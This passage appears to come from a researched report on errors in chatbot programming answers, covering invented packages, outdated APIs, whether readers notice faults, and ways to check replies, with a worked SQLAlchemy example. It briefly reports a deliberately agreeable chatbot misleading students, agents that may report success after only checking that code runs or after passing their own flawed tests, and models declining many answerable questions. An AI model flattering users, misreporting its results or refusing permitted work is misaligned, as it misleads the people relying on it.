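Use of the old function explains only some of the failures. Among programs that did not follow the update, 42.1% left out the required function and 16.4% used the old one. Among programs that followed the update but did not run, wrong parameters were a common cause (26.6%). The models tested were mostly small or old, including CodeLlama and GPT-4o-mini, so the leading models of 2026 may follow documentation more reliably.

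#### Searching for the current documentation

These results also suggest that web search has a limit, since a model that finds the right page still has to use it correctly. When Misra and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 pages retrieved from a collection of library documentation, its success rate rose from 48.5% to 58.5%. Their retrieval system found only about half of the relevant pages, so a better one might have helped more.

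As an agent that could search the open web with DuckDuckGo, GPT-4o solved 23.9% of the problems, less than half its rate without any tools. The agent also received different instructions and worked in several steps, so the search results may not have caused the drop. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 41.7% with the same search engine and 55.3% when it could also run its code, so running code can add a lot to search on version problems.

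### Less common languages

Fan and colleagues tested 17 model configurations on four programming languages, and 15 of them had their lowest hallucination rate in Python. Of the other two, Gemini 3 Pro did equally well in Python and R, and GPT-5.2 with reasoning did slightly better in R. The disadvantage of a rarer language varied greatly between models. DeepSeek V3.2 without reasoning had a rate 34 points higher in Elixir than in Python, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a rate only 1.4 points higher.

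Churilov's results seem to conflict with this, because all five of his models invented packages more often in Python than in JavaScript. Both studies include Claude Haiku 4.5:

| Study | What counts | Percentage of | Results for Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fan and colleagues | An invented installation command, import or function call | Replies | Python 52.0%, R 62.0%, Elixir 67.3%, Scala 68.7% |
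| Churilov | An invented package | Package mentions | Python 4.4%, JavaScript 2.0% |

The results are compatible. Fan and colleagues did not test JavaScript, and Churilov did not test R, Elixir or Scala. Python is far more common than Elixir, so a model's training data contains many more examples of it. Python and JavaScript are both very common, and the difference between their results may come from how programmers name packages.

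The faults also differ, since most of the inventions Fan and colleagues found were function calls. A model can be accurate about Python's functions and still invent package names. The different denominators do not explain the conflict, because the gap is even wider when counted per reply. Claude Haiku 4.5 invented a package in 4.2% of its Python replies and 0.7% of its JavaScript replies.

Whether JavaScript or Python has the higher rate of invented packages has also changed over time. In 2024, Spracklen and colleagues found that 21.3% of JavaScript packages and 15.8% of Python packages were invented. Fewer package studies cover less common languages, although *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* (2026) has extended the work to Rust.

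To test how a chatbot handles subjects it knows little about, an assessor should ask about a real but obscure library and check the reply against the library's documentation. A made-up library is an easier test because models are more likely to decline questions about made-up items, as Fan and colleagues found with artworks and research papers. In that experiment, reasoning made GPT-5.2 more likely to decline but tended to make the DeepSeek models less likely to do so.

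Web search also affected the models differently. For GPT-5.2 with reasoning, it reduced the share of flagged replies from 34.0% to 16.0% in Scala and from 29.3% to 18.0% in R. For Claude Opus 4.5, the share rose slightly in Scala, from 29.3% to 32.0%, and stayed at 30.0% in R.

Small models can benefit from retrieved information too. In *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code*, retrieval reduced the average share of invented Python packages from 24.7% to 11.5%.

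### Code that only the user has

A model cannot have learned a company's private code unless that code was in its training data. It can still guess what a function does from its name, and the guess is often right. A useful test therefore needs a function that does something unexpected, such as this invented one:

```python
def load_settings(path):
    if not os.path.exists(path):
        return DEFAULTS
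    return read_file(path)
```

The assessor first asks what `load_settings` does when the file is missing, without showing the code. The chatbot should ask to see the function, but it may guess that the function stops with an error, as many functions of this kind do. The assessor then pastes in the code and asks again. The function actually returns the default settings, so a chatbot that still predicts an error has not followed the code.

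The models that Mohammed and colleagues tested did worse on questions about a project's own behaviour than on questions about libraries. Published results probably underestimate this gap, because the projects were public and popular and the models may have seen some of the code in training.

Web search cannot find private code and can mislead someone checking an answer. Fan and colleagues point out that a search for a single function call may find nothing because the reply defines the function. Checking calls one by one would have counted such functions as invented, so they gave their automatic judge the whole reply. A function may also be defined elsewhere in the project, so a programmer should search there before deciding that it does not exist.

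Churilov describes a 2021 disclosure showing that a public package can silently replace a company's internal package of the same name. If a chatbot recommends installing an internal package, finding that name in the public registry does not confirm the advice, because the public package may be somebody else's software.

### Questions with missing facts

A user might ask how to add a row to a pandas table without saying which version they have. `DataFrame.append` was removed in version 2.0, but `pd.concat` works in both older and newer versions, so the chatbot can recommend it without asking. When no single answer covers the likely cases, the chatbot should ask for the missing fact or state its assumption.

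YapBench, the test of unnecessary length, includes messages with almost no detail, such as "it doesn't work" and "fix this". A suitable reply is "What do you need help with?" Borisov and colleagues found that several models tended to "fill the vacuum" with content nobody had asked for.

The length of these replies is indirect evidence, because a long reply can still ask the right question. GPT-5.2's typical excess of 190 characters is enough to ask for the code, the error message and the version. GLM-4.5's typical excess of about 1,200 characters is much more likely to contain guesses. The 60 messages also include emojis, random typing and "thanks", so the medians cover more than programming requests.

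For a direct test, an assessor could take complete programming questions and remove from each one fact that changes the answer. Labellers would then record whether the chatbot asks for the missing fact, states an assumption, covers the alternatives or guesses without saying so. The test should also include the complete questions, because a chatbot that always asked for more information would otherwise get a perfect score.

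Misra and colleagues gave coding assistants a file containing the library's name, its version and an unfinished function, sometimes with a description of the task and sometimes without.

| Assistant and model | Solved without the description | Solved with it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 32.0% | 48.8% |
| Cline, GPT-4.1 | 38.4% | 54.6% |
| Goose, GPT-4.1 | 19.2% | 55.5% |
| Goose, GPT-4o | 36.3% | 36.9% |

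Three of these four combinations did much better with the description, even though all the assistants could use the internet and run commands. An assistant could learn how a seaborn function works by searching, but not that the user wanted a bandwidth of 1.5.

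## Whether readers notice the faults

The reader is often the only one who can catch a chatbot's error before it reaches a program. Kabir and colleagues tested how well readers do this by asking 12 programmers to rate ChatGPT's answers alongside human ones.

### A test with 12 programmers

Seven of the participants were graduate students, four were undergraduates and one was a software engineer. They had three to eight years of programming experience. The researchers drew eight Stack Overflow questions at random from the 517 they had labelled. ChatGPT's answers to five of the eight were wrong.

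For each question, participants read two answers with the same formatting, one at a time and in random order. They rated each answer's correctness, comprehensiveness, conciseness and usefulness from 1 to 5, then chose the one they preferred and guessed which one ChatGPT had written. They could search the web, read documentation and run code, but could not look up the question on Stack Overflow or enter it into ChatGPT. Each person covered about five questions in 20 minutes, or roughly two minutes per answer. This produced 56 pairs of ratings.

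When an answer was wrong, participants failed to notice 39% of the time, even though they tried to check. All 12 ran code from at least one answer, 10 read the answers looking for flaws in the reasoning, and 7 looked up unfamiliar terms and concepts. Participants often missed errors when finding them required running code in a development environment or reading long documentation.

The 39% is a rough figure. If participants saw the eight questions about equally often, only about 35 of the 56 ChatGPT answers they rated were wrong, so the margin of error is about 16 percentage points. Kabir and colleagues do not report how often participants rejected correct answers. But participants did not call everything wrong, since they rated the human answers 4.41 for correctness on average and ChatGPT's 3.21.

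Ordinary readers could be better or worse than the participants at noticing faults. The participants knew they were judging answers, and they had a second answer to compare with, which four of them said helped. Someone who asks a chatbot usually has one answer and expects it to work, but they can also try it on their own program and have no 20-minute limit.

### Preferring a wrong answer

Participants preferred ChatGPT's answer in 35% of the pairs, and 77% of the ChatGPT answers they preferred were wrong. Most of ChatGPT's answers in the test were wrong, so the 77% figure doesn't by itself show that errors attracted participants. If they had ignored correctness, about 63% of the ChatGPT answers they preferred would have been wrong.

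The gap between 63% and 77% could easily be chance. The published figure of 77.27% corresponds to 17 out of 22 choices. If each choice had an independent 5/8 chance of falling on a wrong answer, 17 or more of the 22 would do so about 11% of the time. (The exact count is uncertain, because 35% of 56 pairs is between 19 and 20, not 22.)

The result is still discouraging, because readers who recognised and avoided every wrong answer would have scored 0%. Ten of the 12 participants named correctness as a main reason for their preferences, but it seems to have had little influence when participants preferred ChatGPT.

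In interviews, Kabir and colleagues asked participants why they had missed errors. Seven mentioned explanations that seemed logical and solutions that were thorough and easy to read. Six mentioned their own lack of expertise, and two said that ChatGPT's human-like writing had made them trust it. Four participants liked ChatGPT's polite, well-structured writing, while two preferred the casual style of the human answers. These are participants' own explanations after the fact, and the study did not vary the style of an answer to see whether people missed more errors.

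Participants recognised ChatGPT's answer 81% of the time, mostly from its language, length and structure. They were better at identifying the source than at noticing errors. Hiding the source was therefore only partly successful, and participants' opinions of ChatGPT may have influenced their ratings.

### Formal and confident wording

To describe ChatGPT's style more precisely, Kabir and colleagues compared another 2,000 ChatGPT answers with the accepted human ones. They used Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count, a program that counts words in categories such as tentative language ("perhaps") and certainty ("always"). For each category, they calculated

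relative difference = (ChatGPT's average − human average) / human average.

For example, if tentative words made up 2.0% of the human answers, a relative difference of −10% would mean they made up 1.8% of ChatGPT's.

| Category | What it covers | Relative difference |
|---|---|---|
| Analytic | Abstract, complex thinking | +21% |
| Clout | Confident or influential expression | +13% |
| Causation | Words such as "because" | +24% |
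| Tentative | Words such as "perhaps" | −10% |
| Certainty | Words such as "always" | −4%, not significant |
| Negative emotion | Words such as "hurt" | −34% |
| Informal language | Slang, fillers and the like | −54% |

ChatGPT's answers were more formal, more confident and less tentative. They did not contain more words expressing certainty, so the confidence came from other features of the writing. The researchers noticed phrases such as "this will certainly fix it", but the word counts do not show that such phrases were typical.

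A separate sentiment analysis program classed 85% of ChatGPT's answers and 73% of the human ones as positive. Openly negative answers were rare in both groups, with 2 from ChatGPT and 21 from people.

This analysis fits what participants said about ChatGPT's persuasive style, but it does not show that the style caused them to miss errors. Nobody labelled the 2,000 answers as right or wrong, so it is also unknown whether ChatGPT sounded less confident when it was wrong. If its tone was the same either way, readers could not have used it to spot errors.

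### Readable answers from newer models

The hardware engineers in the study by Hu and colleagues found the model's answer easier to read on 58.3% of questions, preferred the human answer on 35.1%, and called the other 6.6% ties. They also judged so many of the model's answers verbose that at least 27% must have been both verbose and easier to read than the human answer.

The increase from 35% in the earlier study to 58.3% does not show that preference for chatbots rose. The 12 programmers chose the answer they preferred overall, while the engineers chose the one that was better to read. An engineer could find the model's answer more pleasant to read and still use the human one. The engineers could also see which answer came from a model, and they did not judge correctness.

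Readable text does not necessarily help people fix their programs. In *Beyond the Traceback* (2026), programmers worked with either Python's standard error messages or versions rewritten by a language model. They rated the rewritten messages, especially the concise ones, as easier to read and less mentally demanding. But the researchers found that these ratings clearly diverged from the objective results. They advise against evaluating such explanations by readability or preference alone.

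### ChatGPT against Stack Overflow in 2023

*Which is a better programming assistant?* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2023) reports an early experiment in which 44 students each had an hour for a single programming task. Each student could use only one source of help, either ChatGPT or Stack Overflow, and the researchers scored their code out of 100.

| Type of task | ChatGPT users | Average score | Stack Overflow users | Average score |
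|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing algorithms (3 tasks) | 13 | 38.7 | 12 | 5.0 |
| Using libraries (1 task) | 3 | 56.2 | 3 | 27.4 |
| Debugging (2 tasks) | 7 | 65.9 | 6 | 84.2 |

ChatGPT users did better than Stack Overflow users at writing new code and worse at debugging. All 23 ChatGPT users produced code that ran, compared with 15 of the 21 Stack Overflow users. Code that ran could still score poorly, and two of the five ChatGPT users on one algorithm task scored only 2 points.

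The groups were too small to show which source was better for debugging. On one of the two debugging tasks, the Stack Overflow users averaged 90 and the ChatGPT users 70, but one ChatGPT user scored 0 and the other three averaged 93. On the other task, the ChatGPT users also scored lower (61.7 against 78.3), with three people in each group. The large gap on algorithms is partly due to missing material, since the most common complaint about Stack Overflow was that it had too few answers.

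Afterwards, ChatGPT users rated its helpfulness at 4.0 out of 5, while Stack Overflow users rated their site's at 2.5. The ChatGPT users had clearly noticed faults, since their comments included 25 complaints about wrong or outdated answers, but they still found the chatbot helpful. They may have been right, because more than half of them were working on algorithms, where ChatGPT users scored far higher than Stack Overflow users. The scores are now only of historical interest because they came from the 2023 version of ChatGPT.

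### What developers report

In its 2025 survey, Stack Overflow asked developers what frustrated them about AI tools. Waters (2026), in *Developers Lean on AI More, But Report Growing Doubts About Accuracy*, reports that 66% chose solutions that are "almost right, but not quite", and 45% chose the extra time it takes to debug AI-written code. Stack Overflow's *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI* (2025) swaps these percentages. That is probably a mistake, because the company's press release, *2025 Developer Survey Reveals Trust in AI at an All Time Low* (2025), also links the 45% to debugging.

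The 66% is a share of developers, not of answers, so it does not show how often an answer is almost right. It also depends on developers noticing the faults, so it can miss those who copied a wrong answer without realizing it.

Stack Overflow also asked about trust in the accuracy of AI tools. In 2025, 33% of respondents trusted it and 46% distrusted it. In 2026, the company asked how far people trusted the output of AI tools or agents as part of their workflow, and offered a different set of replies. According to Stack Overflow, 14,304 people answered:

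| Reply | Share |
|---|---|
| I trust it when I can easily verify the output | 48.0% |
| I trust it for many tasks, but not important work decisions | 16.3% |
| I trust it for low-risk work tasks only | 16.3% |
| I do not trust it for most work tasks | 12.3% |
| I trust it for many tasks, including important work decisions | 6.6% |
| Not sure / I do not use AI tools | 0.5% |

Stack Overflow adds up the four replies that express some trust and presents the total, 87%, as a huge increase from 31% the year before. The 31% matches neither of the trust figures the company published for 2025 (33% and 29%). More importantly, the questions measure different things. In 2025, people rated how accurate they thought the output was, while in 2026 they chose the conditions under which they would rely on it.

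A developer who tests every AI answer because many are wrong might have said in 2025 that they distrusted the accuracy of AI tools. In 2026, the same developer could truthfully say that they trust the output when they can easily verify it. They would move from the distrustful group to the trusting one without changing their mind. The newer question also covers agents, whose output may be easier or harder to check. To measure the change in trust, Stack Overflow would have to ask at least some of the new respondents the old question.

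In the 2026 replies, only 6.6% of respondents trusted AI for many tasks, including important decisions, and almost half said their trust depended on being able to check its answers.

### Checking the sources

Links to sources can make answers easier to check. In the 2026 survey, 93% of 13,945 respondents considered it at least somewhat important for AI answers to cite their sources, and 52% considered it very important. The question was about importance, so the result doesn't show whether people open the links, although Stack Overflow presents it as evidence of how they verify answers.

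An experiment outside programming suggests that people can miss errors even when they have the material to find them. In a small pilot for *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), 21 people each judged three chatbot replies about everyday decisions. One reply was correct, one contradicted a supporting source, and one broke a requirement in the person's instructions. Six people identified the broken requirement, but only one identified the contradiction. A similar contradiction in programming would be a reply that links to the right documentation page but misstates what a function does.

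In the main experiment, half of the 180 participants answered two clarifying questions about their preferences before each reply. They felt better understood and were more satisfied, but they spent less time reviewing the replies and more often accepted faulty ones unchanged. They were especially likely to accept an error in the part of the decision that a question had covered. In an apartment search, for example, the chatbot could follow the user's preference about viewings but break a requirement the user had stated for viewings.

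In the main experiment, 143 of the 180 participants said that they always or often compared options and checked details when using AI in daily life. A chatbot that asks a programmer for the library version may give a more suitable answer, but the programmer still has to check that the answer fits that version. Programmers have the advantage of being able to run the code, so the effect may be larger or smaller for them.

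### Beginners and experts

In a smaller survey from February 2026, Stack Overflow found that 36% of early-career and 39% of mid-career developers turned to AI first when learning something, compared with 29% of experienced developers, who also distrusted AI the most. Experienced developers may therefore see fewer AI errors before consulting another source, but the survey does not show whether they are better at noticing them.

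Kabir and colleagues found no significant link between expertise in a question's topic and overlooking a wrong answer, but their sample was too small to rule one out. If half of the roughly 35 wrong answers concerned topics the reader knew well, the share overlooked would have to differ between the two halves by about 32 percentage points to be statistically significant. The researchers also relied on participants' own ratings of their familiarity and let them skip unfamiliar topics, which would have removed some of the cases where a lack of knowledge mattered most.

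Beginners can overlook serious faults. In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) asked 24 students with basic knowledge of machine learning to improve two models, each with four planted errors. In one model, for example, the data contained ten times as many cases of one kind as of the other. The students used a different chatbot for each model, one that tended to correct their misconceptions and one that agreed with them.

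With the agreeable chatbot, students corrected fewer of their misconceptions, followed more unhelpful advice and ended up with worse models, but 71% noticed no difference between the two chatbots. Students also rated both equally helpful and reliable. A beginner who suggests the wrong cause for a bug may take the chatbot's agreement as confirmation. The researchers deliberately made one chatbot agreeable, so the experiment does not measure how often ordinary chatbots mislead people this way. It also included no experts for comparison.

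*Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code* (2025) cites earlier research showing that both novices and experts find it difficult to detect errors in code from language models. In a debugging experiment reported in *Do AI models help produce verified bug fixes?* (2025), programmers without AI help solved more tasks correctly overall and submitted fewer wrong solutions. Novices clearly did better with AI, while experienced programmers did somewhat better without it. However, programmers who knew Eiffel well, the language used in the experiment, seemed to benefit most from AI.

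Beginners could miss more errors than experienced programmers and still gain more from a chatbot. Someone who could not have fixed a bug alone loses little by trying a wrong answer, provided that they test it. An experienced programmer may lose time on a plausible but wrong suggestion when they could have fixed the bug themselves.

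## Reducing the faults when asking and checking

Programmers can prevent some of these faults by asking differently, and catch others by checking the reply before they use it. A real debugging question shows what each step contributes. Bappon, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Aligned Enhancement of Programming Answers with LLMs Guided by User Feedback*, describe a Stack Overflow user who was writing a web service with the Python framework FastAPI. The program used SQLAlchemy, a library that builds database queries, to find the datasets belonging to a list of projects, but it stopped with an `AttributeError`. The first human answer correctly explained that the request data were in a dictionary, which needs square brackets instead of a dot. It gave this query:

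```python
stmt = select(custom_datasets).where(
    custom_datasets.c.project_id in body["project_ids"]
)
res = db.execute().all()
```

A commenter then reported that the filter still found nothing, although the table contained a matching row. Two faults remained. The call to `execute` did not include the query, and the code used Python's `in` inside `where`, which does not work. Python evaluates `in` immediately and gets `False`, so no row can meet the query's condition. SQLAlchemy provides the `in_` method for this.

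### State the versions and the context

This step reduces outdated advice and guesses about facts the asker left out. For the SQLAlchemy question, the message might read:

> I use SQLAlchemy 2.0 with FastAPI. A request for project 7 should return one dataset. The full function, the table definition and the error message are below. List every fault you find, then give one corrected version. If you need anything else, ask me first.

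The version matters because SQLAlchemy 1.3 expected a list, as in `select([custom_datasets])`, which version 2.0 rejects. The expected result matters even more, because without it a chatbot can solve the problem as stated just by removing the `AttributeError`.

In the tests described earlier, most coding assistants solved more problems when given a description of the task, and models located bugs more accurately when given the bug report. But a model can still reason badly about information it has. Sistla, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Verified Code Reasoning by LLMs*, asked an agent based on Google's Gemini whether two pieces of C++ code were equivalent. One called `has_value()` and the other `IsEmpty()`, and the agent wrongly assumed from the names that the functions were exact opposites. It made the same mistake after receiving both definitions.

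### Ask for one complete solution

Asking for a single solution and a short explanation reduces redundancy and verbosity. In *Ensuring Reproducibility in Generative AI Systems for General Use Cases* (2025), the instruction "Please write as concisely as possible" raised the average conciseness score of three OpenAI models from 44.8 to 57.2 and lowered correctness by 1.7 percentage points. Large models seem to respond more strongly to such requests than small ones. In *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026), an instruction to be brief cut large models' median answer by 60%, from 197 tokens to 78, while small models' answers shrank by only 15%. Neither study focused on debugging questions.

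Hu and colleagues tested a more elaborate method on their 363 hardware questions. A model classifies the question and drafts an answer, which the system splits into solutions and surrounding text. Copies of the model, given the roles of proposer, challenger and reflector, then debate which solutions to keep. Finally, the system keeps, shortens or deletes each piece of surrounding text, depending on the type of question.

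| Average for four models | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solutions per answer | 4.00 | 2.51 | −37% |
| Length of surrounding text | 1,043 | 717 | −31% |
| Quality of the solutions, out of 5 | 3.71 | 4.67 | +0.96 |
| Quality of the surrounding text, out of 5 | 3.72 | 4.23 | +0.51 |

A language model scored the quality of the answers, and Hu and colleagues acknowledge that it may favour concise ones. They did not test the solutions with hardware design tools, so the higher scores do not show that the answers solved more problems. The surrounding text shrank by 39% to 57% for conceptual questions, depending on the model, but by only 11% to 23% for requests for new code.

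Hu and colleagues also tried a single prompt that told two of the models to remove redundancy while keeping different solutions. The resulting answers kept less of the accepted answers' core content than the framework's final answers, and less even than its unrefined drafts. For Qwen3.5, the single prompt kept 37.5%, compared with 43.2% in the drafts and 48.1% in the final answers. For DeepSeek-V4, the figures were 54.3%, 56.5% and 59.4%.

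The user also has to ask for a complete solution. The SQLAlchemy code had three faults, and a reply that corrects only the square brackets is short and accurate but leaves the user without any data.

### Supply the current documentation

Pasting the relevant documentation into the prompt reduces invented functions and outdated usage, especially for less common libraries. *When LLMs Meet API Documentation* (2025) reports that documentation increased correct use of 1,017 APIs from four less common Python libraries by 83% to 220%. These are relative increases, so a model that was right 20% of the time without documentation would be right 37% to 64% of the time with it.

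The examples in the documentation seem to matter most. *BIM Information Extraction Through LLM-based Adaptive Exploration* (2026) summarizes that study and reports that removing the examples lowered accuracy from 0.66–0.82 to 0.22–0.39. The user with the SQLAlchemy question can paste the section about filtering rows with `where`, including its code, without yet knowing that the answer is `in_`.

Pasting in the whole manual is less useful. *DeepGroundRepair* (2026) cites research in which relevant code from a project improved a model's output and irrelevant code made it worse. Kou and Chen (2026), in *Automating API Documentation from Crowdsourced Knowledge*, also note that much official documentation is obsolete or incomplete. They generated documentation from Stack Overflow posts, and 34.4% of the knowledge in it was missing from the official pages.

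### Confirm that each name exists and is the intended one

This step catches invented functions and packages. For a function, one line of code is often enough:

```python
hasattr(custom_datasets.c.project_id, "in_")   # True
hasattr(custom_datasets.c.project_id, "isin")  # False
```

The name `isin` comes from pandas, so a chatbot could easily suggest it here. But the faulty `in` would also pass a check that the name exists, because it is a real Python operator, so the user has to look up what the name does as well.

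Packages present the same problem. In *Names Can Hurt*, Raj and Sahu (2026) built a detector of suspect package names for small models that people can run on their own computers. It collects the package names from the code in a reply and looks them up on PyPI. If a name is missing, the detector checks a list of 24 import names that differ from the package name, such as `cv2` for `opencv-python`. If the name exists, a classifier judges from the name and the registry's information whether the package looks genuine. When the detector flags a name, the model tries again at a higher temperature, and if that fails, a larger model takes over.

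| Stage | Prompts | Clean replies |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, first attempt | 300 | 186 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, second attempt | 114 | 28 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 85 | 14 |
| Whole process | 300 | 228 (76%) |

A service limit kept one of the 86 remaining prompts from reaching the larger model. The larger model failed on 71 of the other 85, often by inventing the same names as the smaller model. Raj and Sahu suggest falling back to a model from a different family, but they did not test this.

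105 of the prompts were designed to provoke invented package names, so the 76% does not represent everyday use. The small model failed both attempts on 73% of the prompts in the worst group, but on none of the data engineering prompts. "Clean" refers only to package names, so the code could still be wrong.

Checking only whether a name exists on PyPI would have missed 90 of the 179 names the detector flagged, counting repeats. For example, somebody has registered `faiss`, but the well-known search library of that name is distributed as `faiss-cpu` and `faiss-gpu`, so finding `faiss` on PyPI doesn't show that it is the intended package.

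However, many of the 90 warnings may be false alarms. At least 54 concern names such as `faiss`, `pil` and `skimage`, which are the correct import names of popular packages, apart from capitalization. The detector collects names from import lines as well as install commands, and it checks its list of import names only if PyPI has no package with that name. This order stops an attacker from getting a malicious package approved by registering a listed import name, but it can also make the detector flag correct code.

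A much simpler rule, which flags any package with neither a listed maintainer nor a link to GitHub, worked as well as the classifier. Both methods can flag new but genuine packages, and an attacker could add convincing details to a fake one. A programmer who is unsure can look for the install command on the project's own website.

### Run a case that would expose a wrong diagnosis

Running the code can reveal wrong logic and incomplete fixes, but only if the test distinguishes a right diagnosis from a wrong one. If the missing square brackets had been the only fault, a request for project 7 would now return its dataset. The user can check this with a small test table that has one row for project 7 and one for project 8:

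```python
wrong = select(custom_datasets).where(custom_datasets.c.project_id in [7])
right = select(custom_datasets).where(custom_datasets.c.project_id.in_([7]))
print(len(db.execute(wrong).all()))   # 0
print(len(db.execute(right).all()))   # 1
```

The first result shows that the original diagnosis was incomplete. The row for project 8 is there to catch a "fix" that removes the filter, which would return both rows. An empty table would be useless because every version would return nothing.

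When Bappon and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Flash the original answer and the comments, it added the missing query to `execute` but kept `in`, so its version would run without an error but find nothing.

If the test fails, the user can ask for another attempt, although this helps less each time. In *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation*, Rathnasuriya and Yang (2026) had four small models write up to 50 programs for each of 378 short Python tasks. The number of unsolved tasks fell quickly at first and then levelled off. After 50 attempts, about 45 to 90 tasks remained unsolved, depending on the model.

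Elaborate techniques may not work better than having the model write several programs and using a ranking program to pick one. Kadam compared this simple approach with 66 published methods for making code more readable, faster or more secure. Only one method clearly beat it at that method's main goal, about as many as chance would produce.

### Check the claims that running cannot test

The test above covers only the query. The original function receives the list of projects in the body of a GET request, which some proxies do not support, so the code could work on the developer's machine but fail once deployed. To find such problems, the user can list the answer's assumptions and look up each one. This also catches false explanations of working code.

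Sistla and colleagues automated part of this work with formal verification, which uses logic to check whether a conclusion follows from stated facts. They applied it to bugs in which a program uses a variable before it has a value. An agent explains the bug, and a language model translates the explanation into facts, for example that `data_` has no value at line 375 and that its contents reach `buffer` at line 2538. A separate program then checks whether these facts link the variable to the place where the buggy code uses it. The check fails if the explanation or its translation leaves out a link.

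The agent explained each of 20 bugs five times. People judged 88 of the 100 explanations valid. The verifier confirmed 18 of the valid explanations when the model extracted the facts once, and 36 when it did so five times. These 36 covered 13 of the 20 bugs. The verifier confirmed no invalid explanations, but it failed to confirm most of the valid ones, so an unconfirmed explanation may still be valid.

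In a second experiment, the agent judged whether 20 pairs of programs were equivalent. It was wrong about 8 pairs, and the verifier caught 6 of these errors. The verifier also rejected 3 correct answers, including one about a `switch` statement rewritten with `if` and `else`. The verifier treats functions with different names as different, which is how it caught the mistake about `has_value()` and `IsEmpty()`. A program that labelled every pair different would have caught the same 6 errors but rejected 6 correct answers instead of 3.

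Sistla and colleagues did not check the extracted facts against the code, so an explanation could pass if its reasoning was valid but rested on a false claim, such as that SQLAlchemy translates Python's `in` into a database condition.

### Report the fault and ask for a revision

Once a check has found a fault, the user can describe it and ask for a corrected answer. Bappon and colleagues built a tool, AUTOCOMBAT, that revises Stack Overflow answers in response to readers' comments. They tested it on 790 answers that people had already revised. With the best model, DeepSeek-V3.1, 698 revisions (88%) fully kept the purpose of the human revision, 84 kept it partly, and 8 did not. The researchers judged this by reading the answers, and a revision that keeps the purpose can still contain code that fails.

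The tool instructs the model to apply a requested change even if it looks wrong, which risks introducing faults. In one of the paper's examples, an answer used the style rule `scale(-1, 1)` to flip an image horizontally, and a comment suggested adding `scale(-1, 0)` for the Opera browser. The model added the new rule, which, as printed, would shrink the image's height to zero. Bappon and colleagues present the result as a success.

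Reporting a symptom is safer than prescribing a fix. "A request for project 7 returns no rows, but the table contains one" describes what the user observed without committing the chatbot to a particular cause. After the chatbot revises the code, the user should repeat all the earlier tests, because a revision can break code that used to work.

### The cost of declining to answer

A chatbot can also avoid errors by declining to answer. *KGHaluBench* (2026), a test of general knowledge, includes two small models that were right equally often:

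| Model | Right | Hallucinated | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38.8% | 30.0% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 38.8% | 58.7% | 2.5% |

Llama hallucinated about half as often because it declined far more questions. But a model can decline too many. On the same test, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5 mini each declined about half of the questions. In *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026), GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini stopped hallucinating on a 50-question test when they were told to abstain if evidence was missing, but they also declined 10% of the questions they could have answered.

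The same trade-off affects code, as GPT-5.4-mini's many refusals in the package study by Churilov showed.

How well a cautious model scores depends on the measure. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) introduces a test with questions from several fields, including software engineering. Artificial Analysis, the company that runs it, publishes two measures:

hallucination rate = incorrect / (incorrect + partly correct + not attempted)

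index = percentage correct − percentage incorrect

A model that declined every question would have a hallucination rate of 0%, but an index of 0 out of 100. Applied to the table, the same formula gives Llama an index of 8.8 and Gemma −19.9. In November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that the most accurate models tended to guess, which kept them from leading the index. Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest hallucination rate, at 26%.

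Asking a model to decline when it is unsure does not always work. Rathnasuriya and Yang told their small models to answer only if they were more than 95% confident, and otherwise to reply "I don't know". When the task was to check whether a number is the difference of two squares, one model, OpenCoder, wrote a program that checked for a sum of two squares instead. The other models also tended to write code rather than decline.

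Training may work better. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) reports that a method based on Qwen3-14B answered more questions from a trivia collection with fewer errors, but does not treat this as evidence that the method would decline reliably on other questions.

For code, a system can run several solutions before deciding whether to answer. In *Task Abstention for Large Language Models in Code Generation*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) have a model write a set of solutions and tests, then run all the solutions and group those with the same outputs. In one version, the system declines the task if no group is large enough. On average, the share of declined tasks that the model would have failed was 26.5 percentage points higher than with the best rival method. The researchers did not use the share of hard tasks declined as a main measure, because a system could score well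 on it by declining almost every task.

The tests can create false disagreements. For example, three correct programs for Fibonacci numbers may respond differently to a negative input, which the task does not define. Zhou and colleagues therefore discard tests that make many solutions crash or produce very different outputs. False agreement is harder to detect. If ten solutions to the SQLAlchemy question all used `in`, their outputs would match because they would all return nothing.

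A reply that declines to answer can still contain errors. *PhantomBench* (2026), which tests models with questions about things that do not exist, checked 64 such replies and found false or invented information in 11 of them (17%).

### What coding agents fix and what they miss

A coding agent can carry out several of these steps itself. With the original SQLAlchemy code, it would see the `AttributeError` and switch to square brackets. A second error would show that `execute` needs a query. The code would then run and return an empty list, with no further error. The agent would keep looking if its test required one row for project 7, but it might report success if it checked only that the code ran.

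Agents are good at removing faults that cause an error message, such as invented functions, missing packages and wrong parameters. But they can miss a misunderstanding of the task, especially if they write their own tests. For example, an agent that confused the difference of two squares with their sum could make the same mistake in its test, and the program would pass the test.

Code that passes its tests can also be insecure. In Kadam's tests, leading agents wrote working but insecure code for about four in ten tasks in SusVibes, a benchmark based on real software projects. Feedback from programs that scan code for quality problems has limits too. When models used such feedback to revise their code, the scanner found fewer problems, but a language model judging the code rated it lower for every model tested.

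In the SQLAlchemy example, the corrected function returns the datasets of any project the caller names. It passes the test for project 7 even if the caller has no right to see that project. To prevent this, the user has to tell the agent who may see which projects and add a test that checks that an unauthorized request fails.
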